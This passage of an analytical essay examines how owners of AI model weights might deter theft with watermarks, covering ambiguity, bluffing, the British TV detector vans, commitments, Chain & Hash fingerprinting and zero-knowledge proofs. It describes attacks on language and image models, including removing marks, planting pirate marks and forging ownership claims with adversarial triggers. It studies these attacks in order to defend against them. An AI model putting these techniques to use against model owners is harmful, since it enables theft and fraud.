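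In the model, a small state decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power decides whether to attack, and the small state doesn't know which of three types it faces. Doves never attack. Hawks attack even a state that they know is armed. Opportunists attack an unarmed state but leave an armed one alone, unless they think its leader is "crazy", meaning likely, for example, to share the weapons with terrorists.

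If the small state always reveals whether it is armed, opportunists attack it whenever it is unarmed, so it always tries to arm. If it never reveals this, some opportunists hold back because it might be armed. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". Since doubt gives the small state some protection, it has less reason to pay for weapons, and when they are expensive enough it sometimes doesn't try to arm.

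The big power can gain from this ambiguity. Hawks and doves never lose from it, because they wouldn't use the information and they prefer the small state to be less likely to be armed. Opportunists lose information they would have used. All three gain only if the programme's cost is in a middle range. If the cost is very high, the small state wouldn't arm even without the ambiguity, and if the cost is very low, the small state would arm regardless.

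The small state may gain or lose. Let σ be the chance that its programme succeeds, W the chance that it faces a timid opportunist whom doubt deters, and T the chance that it faces a bold one who attacks despite the doubt but would have left a visibly armed state alone. An attack costs the small state D if it is unarmed and a smaller amount D′ if it is armed. Ignoring the cost of inspections, a normal small state prefers ambiguity when

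(1 − σ) × D × W > σ × D′ × T.

The left side is the benefit of not being attacked while unarmed, and the right side is the loss from being attacked by mistake while armed.

Something similar happens with marks if thieves can't tell developers apart. Suppose some developers mark every copy, the rest mark none, and all of them say only that copies "may" be marked. With s = 0.8, if 80% of developers mark their models, m is 0.64 for every developer and the thief leaves even the unmarked models alone. If only half do, m is 0.4 for every developer and the thief steals from anyone, including developers whose marks would have deterred the theft if they could have proved them. So ambiguity helps developers without marks when marking is common, and hurts developers with marks when it is rare. It can't deter theft unless some developers mark their models, just as deterrence by doubt requires the small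 state to arm sometimes.

Other assumptions carry over less well. The most important is that revealing strength can provoke an attack, because the big power may conclude that the small state is "crazy". Baliga and Sjöström note that without this assumption, the only stable outcome is full disclosure. The assumption doesn't fit marked AI models, since nobody steals one because it is marked. The risk of showing thieves what to remove could support silence in much the same way, but Baliga and Sjöström's model doesn't include that risk, so its results don't establish that ambiguity would be stable for marks. Their model also assumes infallible inspectors, and nothing comparable exists for checking a mark's durability.

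The welfare argument reverses for fingerprints. Having fewer weapons in the world benefits the big power, and often everyone else, but an owner who skips marking because doubt seems to be enough of a deterrent loses the chance to trace a stolen copy. Marks are also usually cheap, and the model gives little reason to expect ambiguity to change the small state's behavior when arming is cheap.

### Uncertain punishment

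Criminologists have tested whether an unclear risk of punishment deters people more than a clear one. In an early laboratory experiment on tax evasion, which Barnum and Nagin describe, Casey and Scholz varied both the risk of being caught and how precisely they stated it. Stating the risk vaguely made people less willing to cheat when it was around 10%, but more willing when it was around 90%.

Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues (2011), in *On ambiguity in perceptions of risk*, found that ambiguity made punishment a stronger deterrent when people thought the risk was low, and a weaker one when they thought it was high. The pattern appeared both in college students given hypothetical choices and in data from Pathways to Desistance, a long-running study of serious young offenders with 1,354 members in total (Walters, 2020, *Criminal thinking as a moderator of the perceived certainty-offending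 relationship*). The result for offenders is indirect because, as Barnum and Nagin point out, the Pathways data contained no direct measure of how unsure each person was.

Barnum and Nagin explain the pattern by supposing that each person has a highest acceptable risk and a range of guesses about the actual risk. If the middle of the range is below the acceptable level, widening the range puts some guesses above that level, which discourages the crime. If the middle is above it, widening the range puts some guesses below it, which makes the crime more appealing. In the running example, a thief whose guesses for m are spread evenly from 0.35 to 0.45 has none above the threshold, but widening the range to 0.2–0.6 puts about a fifth of them above it. An owner with good marks on every copy would do better to be precise, because a thief whose guesses run from 0.4 to 0.8 has about 30% of them below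 the threshold.

To test this, they recruited 1,147 American drivers online and showed each of them three 15-second videos of a car breaking a 70 mph limit. After each video, the drivers estimated the chance of getting a ticket, rated how sure they were on a six-point scale, and said how likely they were to drive that fast themselves. On average, each step towards "very unsure" lowered the stated chance of speeding by 2.5 percentage points. Based on the regression coefficients, raising the perceived risk of a ticket by nine points would have about the same effect.

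The effect came almost entirely from drivers who put the risk at 18% or less. Each step lowered their stated chance of speeding by 3.4 points, compared with only about 0.9 points for drivers who put the risk above 18%. Barnum and Nagin's estimates show the effect fading to nearly nothing at higher risks, although the researchers describe it as reversing.

These percentages are the overall chance of punishment, which for a weight thief is m × c × a. With c × a at 0.48, an m of about 0.38 gives a perceived risk of 18%, and the threshold m of 0.52 gives 25%. A thief with an m of 0.35 sees a risk of about 17%, so nine more points would be just enough to deter the theft. Ambiguity could therefore matter for a thief somewhat below the threshold, but this reading is generous because it applies a small effect on what people say about speeding to a serious and carefully planned crime.

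An owner who hopes to create doubt may also find it hard to do. The researchers measured drivers' uncertainty but did not assign it. Telling drivers that patrols had increased or decreased changed the perceived risk substantially but had no consistent effect on how sure drivers were. This suggests that uncertainty may be partly a matter of temperament, which a press release won't change. In 2016, Pickett and colleagues looked for a separate deterrent effect of ambiguity and found none, although they assumed it would be the same at every level of risk.

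Actual offenders may also mind ambiguity less than other people. *Blunted Ambiguity Aversion During Cost-Benefit Decisions in Antisocial Individuals* reports weaker aversion among impulsive and aggressive participants, and more arrests among people with weaker aversion. These findings may apply to street crime, but they are weak evidence about an engineer or an intelligence officer who plans a theft over several months.

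### Attackers who know there may be decoys

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the experiment closest to announcing marks without describing them. In a day-long exercise, 123 penetration testers, whose job is to break into networks with the owner's permission, each attacked a copy of the same simulated network. It had 50 real machines and, for about half of the testers, 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but that nobody could break into. The researchers told some of the testers in each group that "there may be deception on the network", without saying what kind.

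| Group | Testers | Successful exploits reported, average | Detected attacks on real machines using EternalBlue, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

(EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows machines, and the researchers had left some machines open to it.)

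Decoys accounted for most of the effect, and the warning seems to have added to it. Testers who had been told about possible deception aimed a common attack tool at 3.4 decoys on average, compared with 1.7 for testers who hadn't. They also set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers went looking for the deception, and one tester wrote of having "wasted a lot of time" doing so. Only one of the 123 testers correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys.

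The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, though some testers in that group blamed their failures on decoys that weren't there, and one described a network "filled with deception". The group also reported fewer successes than the group with neither decoys nor a warning, but the difference could be chance because each group had only about 30 people and results varied widely. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate effect. The positive findings also need some caution, because the researchers compared the groups on many measures and mostly left out the comparisons that showed no effect.

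The experiment's main limitation as evidence about marks is that participants could not choose not to attack. It measured how much deception slows people who are already inside a network, while an owner of marked weights wants thieves never to start. Decoys also make attacks fail, so testers see something that fits the warning, but a thief would not notice a mark. Every weight thief who has heard an announcement is therefore like the testers who got the warning but no decoys. The testers also worked alone, had one day for a job that more than half of them said usually takes at least a week, and faced no penalty if detected.

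No one seems to have repeated the experiment at this scale. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* (2023) reanalyses the data and calls the experiment the largest of its kind with human subjects. The closest later study, *'It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You'* (2025), is much smaller. In it, Reeves and Ashenden asked ten security professionals to plan a route through a map of a simulated company network to its administrator accounts, then falsely told all ten that some points on the map were decoys and asked them to plan again.

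Four of the ten could no longer name a specific route. The other six chose slightly longer routes, averaging 7.7 steps instead of 6.7, but that difference could easily be chance in so small a group. One participant said "I might give up and find a softer target". The study had no comparison group that planned twice without hearing about decoys, so some of the change may come from being asked the same question again. The two studies suggest that a warning alone can unsettle professionals when they have under an hour, but there is no good evidence that it still does after a day.

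### Thieves with months to study the question

All of these studies observed individuals, and the professionals in the experiments had a day at most. A company or a state service can spend months working out the odds. Among the drivers, those who drove more often were surer of their estimates. The participant who spoke of finding a softer target also told Reeves and Ashenden that a really sophisticated attacker might buy the decoy product and study it. Knowing what to look for can make a large difference. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI attack system recognised 97% of open-source decoys when its instructions described their telltale signs, and 19% when they didn't.

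The share of copies that are marked is probably the easiest thing to find out about the marks. An informant in the right department may know whether the developer marks every copy or only those for outside customers. Once an organisation learns that the share is, say, 65%, ambiguity aversion no longer helps the owner. The thief may still be unable to tell whether a particular copy is marked, but it knows the rough odds, and organisations take gambles of that kind all the time.

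Organisations may be more cautious than this. An official who approves a theft may lose their career if it goes wrong and gain little if it goes well, so may give the worst case a lot of weight. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested groups or people deciding on behalf of an employer. An owner planning against theft by a company or a state shouldn't count on any extra deterrence from vagueness.

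The research applies much better to a single employee of a licensee who decides in an evening whether to post a file online. That person has little time, no informant and no second copy, and may well be deterred by the statement "some copies may be marked". But if every copy is marked, the owner can say so, and in the running example that deters the employee without relying on a dislike of unknown odds.

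## Bluffing about marks

A bluff is an outright false claim rather than an ambiguous one. The owner says it has marked its weights when it hasn't, or says its marks will survive laundering when it knows they won't.

More people can expose a lie about whether marks exist than a lie about how durable they are. Anyone who prepares copies for customers may notice that no step adds a mark, whereas perhaps only a few testers know how easily a real mark comes off. An owner who lies only about durability can also still use the marks to trace a careless thief who doesn't try to remove them.

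### Marks that nobody has tried to remove

Suppose a developer marks every copy, has never tried to remove the marks, and tells customers that its models carry "robust identifying marks". The marks exist, and the developer doesn't know that they are weak, so this isn't a bluff by the definition above. But it isn't quite honest either, because "robust" suggests that the developer has some reason to think the marks are hard to remove.

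A developer that has marked its models but not tested the marks against removal can truthfully say "Our models are marked." Saying "Our marks have survived removal attempts" would be a lie, even if the marks later turned out to be durable. Saying "Our marks are robust" would present a guess as a fact.

A developer that uses one of the eight schemes Nasery and colleagues evaded completely, and knows about that study, has good reason to expect its marks to fail when it checks for them by query. If it still calls them robust, it is very close to bluffing. A developer could also avoid testing its marks so as not to find out whether they fail, which seems no better than bluffing.

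A mark that fails is harmless to a thief whether its owner lied about it or was too optimistic, so a thief judging an owner's announcement has to allow for honest mistakes as well as lies.

### How many bluffs an announcement can stand

Suppose that 30% of owners have surviving marks and all of them announce it. A share b of the other owners makes the same announcement. The thief hears only the announcement, so the chance that it comes from an owner with surviving marks is

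m = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7b).

If a fifth of the other owners make the claim, m is about 0.68, and the thief in the running example stays away. If three-fifths do, m is about 0.42 and the thief steals. The two cases meet at the threshold when b is about 0.39, the same 39% limit that Bayes' rule gave earlier. (All these figures are illustrative.)

The share of owners without surviving marks who can bluff before the deterrent fails depends heavily on how common those marks are. If only 10% of owners had them, about 10% of the rest could bluff. If half did, 92% of the rest could, and above about 52%, all of them could. Bluffs are credible only if enough of the owners who claim to have marks are telling the truth.

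If owners lose nothing by bluffing, every owner without surviving marks will bluff. Announcements are then the cheap talk described earlier, and m stays at 0.3.

Suppose that bluffing has an expected cost k of 20, for example because it carries a 10% chance of exposure and exposure would cost the owner 200. Suppose also that a thief is certain to steal the model unless deterred, and that the theft would cost the owner 100. If nobody bluffed, thieves would believe every announcement, so some owners would start bluffing to save 100 at an expected cost of 20. Thieves would ignore announcements if everybody bluffed, and some owners would then stop because bluffing saved them nothing.

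The only stable outcome between these is for about 39% of the owners without surviving marks to bluff. The thief is then indifferent between stealing and staying away, and a bluff exactly repays its cost if the thief stays away with probability

k / 100 = 0.2.

Honest owners get the same 20%, because the thief can't tell them from the bluffers. In this example, bluffing doesn't stop entirely until k exceeds 100, the whole loss from a theft. An owner with only a one-in-ten chance of attracting a thief gains less from bluffing, so any k above 10 is enough to stop it. Modest penalties may therefore deter bluffing by obscure developers but not by those whose models thieves most want.

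Honest mistakes alone can exceed the 39%. The earlier estimate of m assumed that 60% of owners have marks and that half of those marks survive, so 30% of all owners have marks that fail. These mistaken owners are about 43% of the owners without surviving marks. If they all announce their marks in good faith, m is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and the thief steals even though nobody has bluffed. If testing led a tenth of them to drop the claim, m would rise to about 0.53, just enough to deter the thief. Better testing could therefore raise the credibility of announcements as much as punishing liars more strictly.

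### What might restrain a bluffer

Employees are probably the most serious risk to a bluff. Suppose 20 people know that a company has no marks, and each has a 2% chance per year of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, in the first year and about 70% over three years. A private tip to a thief removes the deterrent for that thief but leaves the public claim intact, so the owner may keep bluffing long after the likely thieves have stopped believing the claim.

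Bluffing could also expose the owner to legal liability. US federal law prohibits deceptive business practices and materially false statements in connection with the sale of securities. The thief, whom the bluff is meant to deceive, is hardly in a position to complain. Complaints are more likely to come from customers who relied on the claim when they bought access to the weights, or from investors who thought the company's main asset was better protected than it was. They would have to show that the claim was false and that it mattered, which is probably easier for "every copy is watermarked" than for "our watermarks are robust", since the owner can defend the second as an opinion. It is uncertain how far either prohibition would apply to a single vague sentence about marks.

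A bluff, if exposed, can also make people doubt the owner's other statements. A developer that asks customers and governments to trust its word on security has more to lose than a small company with a short history and few customers if a former engineer reveals that its watermark never existed.

All these restraints depend on someone exposing the bluff, and ordinary events may never do that. Suppose a stolen copy appears online and the owner fails to trace it. The owner can say it is investigating and won't discuss its methods, which an owner with real marks might also say.

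### Britain's television detector vans

In Britain, anyone who watches live television needs a licence, and the fee helps pay for the BBC. From 1952 the authorities publicised vans that could tell from the street whether a household had a television switched on. *On The Existence—or Non-Existence—of TV Detector Vans*, an essay on the website LessWrong, notes that the Post Office engineers' journal described several generations of equipment. Early detectors picked up the magnetic field inside an old-fashioned picture tube, and later ones a faint signal from the set's tuning circuit.

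The BBC has been responsible for licence enforcement since 1991, and its contractors trade as TV Licensing. They advertise the secrecy of their detection methods. According to TV Licensing's *How do the detector vans work?*, engineers on different methods work in isolation, so even they don't know how the other methods work.

In October 2006 a member of the public asked the BBC whether its detector vans were a myth, how many detectors it had and how they worked. The BBC answered most of the questions but refused to disclose the number of devices, how often it used them or their technical specifications. Sutton (2014), in *WHISTLE BLOWING ON THE BBC*, reprints part of the official decision on the dispute that followed.

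The BBC argued that this information would help people avoid detection. TV Licensing Blog (2008), a site that campaigns against the way the licence is enforced, quotes it as also saying that disclosure would "change the public's perception of their effectiveness". The BBC believed that a significant number of people would decide not to pay if the deterrent effect were lost.

The Information Commissioner's Office (2008), which rules on freedom of information disputes, decided that October that the BBC could withhold all three items. It had reached the same conclusion in May about a request concerning the vans' use and effectiveness.

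Later decisions let the BBC withhold more information. Brian Bowditch asked whether the BBC tried to detect unlicensed viewing over the internet at all, stressing that he wasn't asking about methods. The First-tier Tribunal (2012) still let the BBC refuse to answer, reasoning that "uncertainty itself encourages compliance". The Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2013) applied similar reasoning to the numbers of search warrants and working vans.

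The BBC didn't win every dispute. The Information Commissioner's Office (2010) decided that the BBC should name the courts where it had applied for warrants. The 2012 and 2013 decisions drew partly on confidential evidence, but neither includes a public estimate of how many people the uncertainty deters.

### What came out about the vans

In 2011 another requester asked whether the BBC had ever used detection evidence in court. The BBC refused to say, but answered after an internal review. TV Licensing Blog's *BBC Confirm Detector Vans Never Used in Court* (2011) quotes its reply: "TVL has not, to date, used detection evidence in Court." The BBC explained that TV Licensing used such evidence to obtain search warrants, then relied in court on what the searches found.

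A few years later the BBC released an internal document by mistake. The document recorded only 116 requests to use detection in the year to March 2015, with none in Scotland or Wales, according to TV Licensing Blog's *BBC Releases TV Licensing Detection Statistics* (2016). The BBC prosecuted 175,555 people for evasion in the following year (National Audit Office, 2016).

The same auditors provide the best evidence that the equipment was real. BBC staff demonstrated it to them in controlled conditions, which left the auditors confident that it could detect viewing on a range of devices other than televisions. They didn't report how often it worked on an ordinary street. A surveillance regulator's 2022 inspection, quoted in TV Licensing Blog's *Surveillance Regulator* (2024), found that only a small number of deployments had led to further enforcement. The inspectors suggested that the equipment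 was "apparently struggling to keep up" with changes in how people watch.

Some sceptics have concluded much more than this. The Register's *BBC's TV detector vans to remain a state secret* reported that many people thought the vans were an imaginary deterrent. When the BBC first refused to answer the question about court evidence, TV Licensing Blog (2011) took the refusal to mean that the effectiveness of such evidence "really is a myth". But the BBC's explanation about warrants accounts for the absence of detection evidence from court just as well. (The blog itself now accepts that detection is real, though rarer and less effective than the BBC would like people to believe.)

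Sutton, who spent two years without a television and received a stream of threatening letters, argued that working vans would have made the letters unnecessary. This is a weak inference, because posting a letter is much cheaper than sending a van, so even an authority with excellent vans would write first. The LessWrong essay offers a more plausible guess, that the first vans worked, the technology later became impractical, and officials probably kept up the vans' reputation as a deterrent. The 2016 demonstration suggests that some capability remained, but the reputation may still have far exceeded it.

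This record suggests that the vans were at least partly real, and that the publicity mostly exaggerated how often the BBC used them and how well they worked. In the formula for deterrence, the publicity raised the perceived chance of a check, c, at least as much as it raised belief in the device. A model's owner could do the same with marks that work well, by implying that it constantly searches for stolen copies when it hardly ever looks.

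### Why households are easier to impress than states

The vans were never the only reason to pay the licence fee. TV Licensing sent about 81 million items of mail in 2025–26, according to its *Licences facts and figures*. The auditor's report in the BBC's *Licence Fee Trust Statement* records about 1.8 million visits by TV Licensing officers that year and puts evasion at about 12%. It also records the BBC's view that no single measure of the return on its work against evasion would capture the deterrent effect. So nobody can say how much compliance, now or in the past, is due to the vans.

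The case does show that an organisation and its regulators can believe in such a deterrent enough to defend it for years. The deterrent might also work on households. In 2014 a licence cost £145 a year and the maximum fine was £1,000, so paying was an easy way to stop worrying, and few people would spend weeks investigating a van to save £145.

A state service that wants a model's weights has far more at stake than a licence fee, so it has strong reason to investigate before it acts. It also has much better sources than the campaigners who pieced together the record on the vans. They had little more than the right to ask questions, yet they obtained the admission about court evidence and, by luck, the figure of 116.

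The BBC can also tolerate more failed bluffs than a developer can. It still collects from more than 20 million licence holders if a few thousand determined sceptics refuse to pay, but a developer loses its weights if even one thief in ten sees through the bluff.

### Is bluffing worth it?

The case for bluffing is that it takes one sentence and some thieves will believe it, as the Welsh burglars seem to have believed the stickers. An owner without marks also loses nothing if the claim leads a thief to launder the weights. If a theft costs the owner 100 and a bluff deters one thief in ten, the bluff saves an average of 10 per would-be thief. It may deter more than one in ten employees who would steal on impulse.

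A company saves very little by bluffing about marks, because it can usually add real ones. A mark like the one Brown and colleagues tested takes almost no effort to add. Schemes that need further training take more, but even a weak mark makes the company's claim that marks exist true and gives it some chance of tracing a careless thief.

Exaggerating the marks' durability is more tempting, because an owner may not know how to make them survive a capable thief's attempts to remove them, however much it spends. It could instead announce the marks and say nothing about durability. A sophisticated thief will notice the omission but would have doubted an exaggerated claim anyway, and a careless thief may not think about durability at all.

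Much of the damage from an exposed bluff also falls on other owners. Suppose thieves think that 30% of the owners without surviving marks make the announcement anyway. Then m is about 0.59, and the thief in the example does not steal from any owner who makes the announcement. If a well-publicised scandal raises that estimate to 50%, m falls to about 0.46, and owners whose marks do survive lose their protection too. The bluffer bears only part of this harm, so developers will bluff more than is good for them as a group unless someone else adds a penalty.

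A bluff can also mislead people on the owner's side. A manager who believes that the marks deter theft may postpone stricter access controls or network monitoring. Suppose those controls would stop 20 of every 100 attempted thefts, while the bluff would deter only 10. An owner that relies on the bluff instead suffers 90 thefts rather than 80. Real marks can lead to the same mistake, but the security team can test them and find out how well they work. A bluff is likely to stay secret longer if fewer people know the truth, but this also makes it more likely that whoever sets the security budget doesn't know it.

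## Proving that marks exist without showing how they work

An owner whose marks are real can try to prove it, which a bluffer can't do. The owner might prove that it chose its marks before the theft, that a particular model carries them, or that they survive laundering. A court mostly needs to know when the owner chose the marks and whether the suspect model has them. A thief deciding whether to steal needs to know whether the marks survive, because a mark that has been removed can't lead to a penalty.

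For the thief in the running example, perfect proof that the copy is marked raises m only from 0.3 to 0.5, just short of the threshold. Proof that such marks survive 70% of the time raises it to 0.42 if the thief still puts the chance of a mark at 0.6. The thief stays away only if the owner proves both, which gives an m of 0.7. (All these figures are illustrative.)

### Sealing the key in advance

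A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The owner combines the secret key with a long random string and puts both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into a short code and that nobody can run backwards. The owner publishes only the code:

code = hash(key, random string).

The owner opens the commitment by revealing the key and the random string, and anyone can then recompute the code. A good commitment is "hiding", meaning that nobody can learn anything useful about the key from the code, and "binding", meaning that the owner can't later find a different key that fits the same code. Without the random string, a thief could hash likely trigger questions until one matched the code.

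Adi and colleagues commit separately to every trigger image and its label, and suggest publishing the resulting codes on a timestamped public board such as a blockchain. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitments for a judge, who checks that the images and labels match the codes, that the labels are wrong, and that the suspect model gives nearly all of those labels.

The timestamp matters because someone who chooses a key after seeing a model can find one that matches almost any model. *HDMark* (Poursiami, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) hides a 64-bit identity in small classifiers for low-power devices and counts 45 matching bits as a detection. In a test of 60,000 wrong keys, about 0.07% passed, so finding a key that passes would take only about 1,400 attempts. To prevent this, *HDMark* has the owner commit to the key and the identity before releasing the model, and the earlier timestamp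 settles rival claims.

For language models, *From Bits to Beliefs* describes an even easier fraud. Its scheme uses a secret labelling to turn a model's answers into bits. A claimant who chooses the labelling after seeing the answers can find their signature in a model that nobody marked.

A published commitment gives a would-be thief almost no information, however. Because the code hides its contents, a commitment to a real key looks the same as a commitment to random nonsense, so a bluffer can publish one too. The commitment instead raises a, the chance that a match has consequences, because a court has more reason to accept a key that the owner fixed in advance. If a rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the belief threshold falls from about 0.52 to 0.46. The thief with an m of 0.3 still steals, but a thief who is sure that the copy is marked has an m of 0.5 and no longer does.

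Owners have been slow to adopt commitments. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, knew of no model with a timestamped commitment. *FIT-Print* (2025) relies on an official fingerprint registry that, according to the paper, did not yet exist. Owners don't have to wait for one, though, because any trustworthy public record of the date will do.

### False claims of ownership

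If anyone can produce a match against any model, a thief can dismiss a genuine match as a coincidence or a fraud. The thief can also add a second mark and claim to be the owner.

Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, added a pirate mark to image classifiers already marked by the method of Adi and colleagues. They used 5,000 of the original training images and at most ten passes of training. The models then recognised the pirate mark 93% to 98% of the time, and their accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most three percentage points.

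Adi and colleagues had foreseen the problem and reported that further fine-tuning could tell the marks apart, because the owner's mark persisted while the pirate's faded. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with the same settings, they got the opposite result. On three of their four tasks, the pirate's mark still worked 82% of the time on average, and the owner's only 57%. A timestamp can identify the owner's mark without this test, because the pirate can't fit a mark to the model before obtaining it. However, the owner has to commit to the mark before anyone else gets a copy of the model.

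Liu, Zhang and colleagues found a fraud that timestamps don't stop. It uses adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Many of these images fool separately trained classifiers in the same way. A dishonest accuser can make a set of them and commit to it as a "trigger set". When a competitor later releases an independent model for the same task, that model makes the predicted mistakes and appears to be stolen.

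With a realistic standard of proof, the fraud worked against all six schemes tested. One target was Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, which was accessible only through queries. It gave the "marked" answer to 68% of the false triggers, above the 42% standard for the scheme of Adi and colleagues. Making the triggers took less than 20 minutes on one graphics chip, not counting training a few helper models.

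To guard against this, the judge can also run the triggers on unrelated models it has trained, and reject any claim that implicates those models too. Alternatively, the judge can choose the triggers, as the registration authority does when it draws the key in *iSeal*. But if the mark is added in training, the owner then has to involve the judge before every release, even though most models never end up in a dispute. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested only image classifiers and assumed that the accuser has training data like the competitor's, an assumption that may not hold for a model trained on private data.

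### Chain & Hash

An owner can also make triggers more credible by giving up the freedom to choose the answers. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That’s My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, start with a set of ten questions and a list of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, the owner computes

hash(this question, all ten questions, the list of replies)

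and uses the last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255, to pick the reply. The owner then trains the model to give these replies. Changing one word in one question changes the reply to every question, so nobody can steer the replies towards what a model already says.

A model passes if at least two of its ten replies match. Russinovich and colleagues measured the chance of an accidental match at no more than about one in a thousand per question, so an unmarked model has at most about a one in 22,000 chance of passing (45 × 0.001²).

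They also argue that forgery is infeasible because the chance of guessing all ten replies is (1/256)¹⁰, but a forger needs only two matches. A forger could collect questions that most chatbots would naturally answer with "Sure" or another phrase on the list. The hash assigns each question its natural answer with probability 1/256, so about one question set in 1,500 produces two or more matches. A computer can reword the questions and recompute the hashes that many times almost instantly. This fraud resembles the one against Amazon's service, and the same precaution works, because a judge would see that unrelated models also pass.

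Chain & Hash can prove to anyone who has the questions and can query the model that it carries a mark. Every hash covers the whole set of questions, so the owner must reveal all ten to prove even two replies. An owner with several sets could give one up by publishing its questions and inviting everyone to put them to the owner's chatbot. This test needs no referee, but it wouldn't prove to a hostile foreign government that the weights carry a mark, because the owner could program the chatbot to recognise the ten questions and return the right replies without one.

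### Opening half of the triggers

Adi and colleagues also wanted an owner to be able to prove in public that a mark exists, any number of times, without using up the key. But observers must be sure the hidden triggers are unusual. Otherwise an owner could commit to pictures of cats with the label "cat", and every good classifier would pass. Somebody has to look at the pictures to rule this out, which means the owner has to reveal them.

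Their solution, which they sketch in an appendix, uses a technique called cut-and-choose:

1. The owner commits to a large set of pictures, each with a wrong label.
2. A coin toss for each picture decides whether the owner must open it.
3. Observers check that the labels on the opened pictures, about half the set, are wrong.
4. The owner trains the model on the unopened pictures only.
5. The owner proves, without opening them, that the model gives nearly all of them their committed labels.

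An owner who slipped in 20 ordinary pictures would escape detection only if all 20 coin tosses went the right way, a chance of about one in a million. The owner derives the tosses from a hash of the commitments, so any change to the set produces new tosses.

The opened pictures show everyone what kind of trigger the scheme uses. Adi and colleagues accept this because their triggers are unrelated abstract images, so seeing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. Revealing examples would be riskier if the triggers followed a pattern, since Kaneko's experiments showed that an outsider with enough examples can learn a simple rule.

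The last step requires a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This means that someone without the secret could have produced a record of the exchange that nobody could distinguish from the real one. In 2018, Adi and colleagues left open the problem of constructing an efficient proof of this kind.

### Zero-knowledge proof of a mark

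Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, built a working system for a different type of mark, one that appears in a model's internal signals when it processes secret inputs. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes it as the first complete framework for proving ownership of a neural network in this way. The owner proves that it knows some trigger inputs, a table of numbers and a 32-bit message for which the following calculation succeeds:

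1. Run the triggers through the suspect model as far as the marked layer.
2. Average that layer's signals and multiply them by the table.
3. Round each result to 0 or 1.
4. Compare these bits with the message, and accept if the share of wrong bits is below a published limit.

The verifier sees the suspect model's weights and the limit, but not the triggers, the table, the message or the choice of layer. A trusted party must first generate one key for making the proof and another for checking it.

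Sheybani and colleagues tested their proofs on two tiny networks. The proof for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with about 670,000 weights, took 45 seconds to make and 29 milliseconds to check. The proof for a small image classifier took 11 seconds to make and 1 millisecond to check. Each proof was about 127 bytes long. Both networks had the mark in the first hidden layer, and a deeper mark would take longer to prove.

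The system assumes that the owner follows the rules. A dishonest owner could choose the table after seeing somebody else's model and make any message appear, much like the fraudulent labelling described in *From Bits to Beliefs*. To prevent this, the owner would also have to prove that the hidden values match an earlier commitment. For deterrence, the more important limitation is that the verifier needs the weights. This is acceptable when a stolen model is already in court, but an owner can't hand the model to would-be thieves to convince them that it is marked.

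Newer proof systems for language models remove that limitation. zkLLM proves that a model produced a certain output while keeping the weights hidden. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights, roughly 10,000 times the size of the digit reader. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied another system to DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, but describes the computation as still intensive.

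Costs have kept falling. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, needed from 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token test on models of 0.125 to 13 billion weights, plus about two minutes per billion weights for the initial commitment. According to *Sable* (2026), a system called FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight in use, with zero knowledge included. At that rate, a proof covering ten triggers of 50 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take

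0.56 × 10⁻¹² × 10¹¹ × 500 = 28 seconds,

apart from fixed costs. An owner could in principle commit to its weights, prove that they contain a mark, and prove that its public chatbot runs on the same weights. That would expose the trick of programming the service to fake the replies. Nobody seems to have built the whole chain for marks in a language model. The closest work, *PVMark* (2025), proves that a piece of text carries a model's statistical trace without revealing the key, but it doesn't examine the weights.

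The computation these proofs require is therefore becoming a minor obstacle. The larger one is that the verifier has to know what calculation the owner is proving, and that calculation is the scheme. An owner could hide the detection program as well, but then a verifier couldn't distinguish it from a program that accepts every model, unless the owner also proved that it rejects unmarked ones. In the systems described here, zero-knowledge proofs hide the key but reveal the scheme, so they suit marks that survive a thief who knows the scheme, but not marks that depend on keeping it secret.

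Proving that a model carries a mark also does not show that the mark would survive laundering. An owner might prove that the mark is still detectable after a particular laundering procedure, but only if someone has specified that procedure in advance.

### An authority that checks in private

A trusted authority can keep both the scheme and the key secret. Adi and colleagues call a mark "privately verifiable" if an owner can convince others that it exists through an honest third party that doesn't release the key. The authority's staff could run the owner's detector on the release copy of a model and on several unmarked models, then announce only whether the detector distinguished the release copy from the unmarked models.

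An authority that checks for the mark can assure anyone who trusts it that the mark is present, and only the people who do the checking learn how the scheme works. If the authority kept several developers' keys, though, it would become an obvious target for model thieves. It would be safer for the authority to do the check on the owner's premises and take nothing away.

### A sealed trial

To learn whether a mark survives, somebody has to try to remove it. In a sealed trial, outside experts would do this in confidence:

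1. The owner commits to its keys and gives marked copies to a referee.
2. Teams of experts try to launder the copies within a fixed budget, without making the model much less useful.
3. The referee mixes the laundered copies with unmarked models and has the owner's detector examine them all, without telling the owner which is which.
4. The referee publishes the survival rate, the rate of false alarms, the budget and the permitted loss of usefulness.

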